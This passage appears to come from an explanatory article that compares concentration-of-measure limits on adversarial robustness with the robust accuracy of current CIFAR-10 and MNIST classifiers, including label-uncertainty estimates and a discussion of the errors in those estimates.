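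For Euclidean budgets, the sets that Mahloujifar and colleagues had already found grow just as little on CIFAR-10. A union of five balls grows from 5.14% to 5.83% at a budget of 0.49, and a half-space found by Gilmer and colleagues' method grows from 5.27% to 5.93%. On MNIST, at a budget of 1.58, the balls grow less than the half-space, from 1.07% to 2.19% compared with 1.18% to 3.92%.

### Errors where the labels are uncertain

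The half-spaces in these estimates are unlikely error sets for a trained classifier. Zhang and Evans show why with two Gaussian classes, where the set with the smallest expansion is a half-space on the side of one class farthest from the other. All the inputs there have the same label, so almost any learning method would classify them correctly. Real errors tend to lie near the border between the classes.

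Suppose the class means are 3σ on either side of the border and errors make up 1% of all inputs. With a budget of σ, the outer half-space grows from 1% to 7.3%. A strip of errors along the border, with the same initial probability, grows to 8.4%, so the difference is small in this example.

To bring the labels into the estimate for photographs, Zhang and Evans measure how uncertain each label is. They used CIFAR-10H, a dataset that records how several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If a share a of the people chose the official label and a share b chose the most popular other label, the image's label uncertainty is

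1 − a + b.

An image's score is 0 if everyone chose the official label, 1 if another label was equally popular, and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1.

Trained networks misclassify ambiguous images more often. For the robust networks then on RobustBench, the misclassified images had an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all images. Zhang and Evans therefore restricted the search to error sets with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. An uncertainty of 0.17 corresponds to an image to which about 8% of people give the same wrong label.

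With a clean error of at least 8% and a budget of 8/255, the estimated limit on robust accuracy is about 82%. Without the restriction to uncertain labels, the half-space method gives a limit of 90%. The best network at the time reached 66%, which was 26 percentage points below its clean accuracy. On these estimates, concentration alone explains about 2 of those points, and the restriction explains about 8 more.

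The 82% is not a proven ceiling. Zhang and Evans built their error sets by adding hypercubes one at a time in a greedy search, with only 5,000 images for the search and 5,000 for testing. A better search could find an ambiguous region that grows less, which would raise the limit. Part of the drop from 90% to 82% may also come from using hypercubes instead of half-spaces. But their hypercube search gave higher limits when unrestricted, so the labels account for at least some of the drop.

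The restriction also makes the definition of adversarial error matter more. The estimates use the altered image's true label, while benchmarks use the original image's label, and these labels are most likely to differ for ambiguous images.

In another experiment, Zhang and Evans let a robust network abstain on the 2% of test images with a label uncertainty above 0.7. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. It would have risen to 60.7% if every removed image had been vulnerable to attack, so most of them were vulnerable. But 2% of the images can account for only a small part of an adversarial error of about 40%.

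### Comparison with current classifiers

Robust accuracy has improved considerably since these studies. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best networks on RobustBench, the newest of which date from 2024. With a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the top network has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) reports 74.97% and 95.76% for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the two robust accuracies are practically equal.

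The table sets these networks beside the estimated limits for CIFAR-10.

| Error set or network | Budget | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 8/255, maximum norm | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Region with uncertain labels | 8/255, maximum norm | 8% | 18% |
| Best network on RobustBench | 8/255, maximum norm | 6.4% | 24.7% |
| Vision transformer | 8/255, maximum norm | 4.2% | 25.0% |
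| Ordinarily trained network | 8/255, maximum norm | 5.2% | 100% |
| Union of five balls | 0.49, Euclidean | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Best network on RobustBench | 0.5, Euclidean | 4.5% | 12.7% |
| Vision transformer | 0.5, Euclidean | 3.0% | 13.9% |

The ordinarily trained network and the half-space both have an error rate of 5.22%. Under attack, the network misclassifies every test image, while the half-space's error rate rises by only about one percentage point. Concentration thus accounts for almost none of the vulnerability of ordinary networks.

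Concentration also accounts for little of the vulnerability of robust networks. At a budget of 8/255, an attack raises the error of the best RobustBench network by 18 percentage points, but by the half-space estimate, concentration forces an increase of only about one point. At a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the increases are 8.2 points for the best network and 0.7 points for the balls.

The gap is smaller under the restriction to uncertain labels. The estimated limit is then 82%, about 7 points above the best robust accuracy, which has risen from 66% to 75%. This comparison is rough because the estimate assumes a clean error of at least 8%. The newer networks make fewer errors, so their limit may be higher.

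Part of the progress came from lower clean error. The attack success rate among correctly labelled images excludes this effect. It was 49% for Madry and colleagues' network, 28% for the best network of late 2020, and 20% for the current leader. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of more training data on a smaller transformer. Without generated images, it had a clean accuracy of 77% and a robust accuracy of 57% against a 40-step gradient attack. When 90% of the training images came from a diffusion model, both accuracies rose by about 17 points, to 94% and 74%, but the attack success rate among correctly labelled images fell only from 26% to 22%.

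Robust networks usually have a higher clean error than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found that the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower on average. This would not happen if concentration were the main obstacle, because a network could then become more robust only by lowering its clean error. Ford and colleagues point out that the result does not contradict the theorems, since classifiers may still be far from the limits that the theorems set, and the half-space estimates confirm that they are.

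On MNIST, Madry and colleagues' network had an adversarial error of 10.7% at a budget of 0.3, which looked close to the box method's limit of 8.3%. The half-space estimate for a similar clean error is 1.75%, so the network is much further from the estimated limit than the earlier comparison suggested. RobustBench has no MNIST ranking, but its best robust accuracies are 44.8% on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255 and 62.1% on ImageNet at 4/255. The sample-based studies did not estimate concentration for these two datasets.

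### Errors in the estimates

Prescott and colleagues divide the error of a sample-based estimate into three parts. The family may not contain the best set, the sample may misrepresent the distribution, and the search may miss the best set in the family. The first and third errors can only make the estimated minimum too high, which exaggerates the role of concentration, as happened in the MNIST comparison. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these two errors add up to at most about one percentage point, because the expansion cannot be smaller than the error set.

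The sample can make the estimate too high or too low, but testing on held-out images removes most of this risk. Prescott and colleagues tested each half-space on about 30,000 images, so the standard error of the 6.28% estimate is 0.14 percentage points. They also repeated the search with five different splits of the data and got nearly the same result each time. These tests assume that new images resemble those in the dataset.

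Imperfect attacks make trained networks look more robust than they are. If the leading network's true adversarial error is above 24.7%, concentration explains an even smaller share of it. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, a missed error has the opposite effect on the conclusion, because it makes the distances look longer and the network look closer to the isoperimetric limit.

The assumed initial error matters little for the half-space estimates. If the half-space for CIFAR-10 grows as it would under a Gaussian distribution, expanding it by 8/255 shifts its border by about 0.09 standard deviations. This raises the error by 0.7 percentage points if the initial error is 3%, and by 2 points if it is 12.7%. The limit with uncertain labels is more sensitive, because it also depends on the threshold of 0.17, which Zhang and Evans took from existing networks. They found that the label uncertainty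 of a network's errors rises with its accuracy. A higher threshold would lower the estimated limit, and a lower clean error would raise it.

All these limits assume a classifier that is correct everywhere outside the chosen error set. Such a classifier exists, since the true labels can be used to define it, but Prescott and colleagues note that it may be impossible to learn. The gap between 6.3% and 24.7% therefore includes any effect of the difficulty of training robust classifiers, and the concentration estimates don't show how much of the gap better training could remove.
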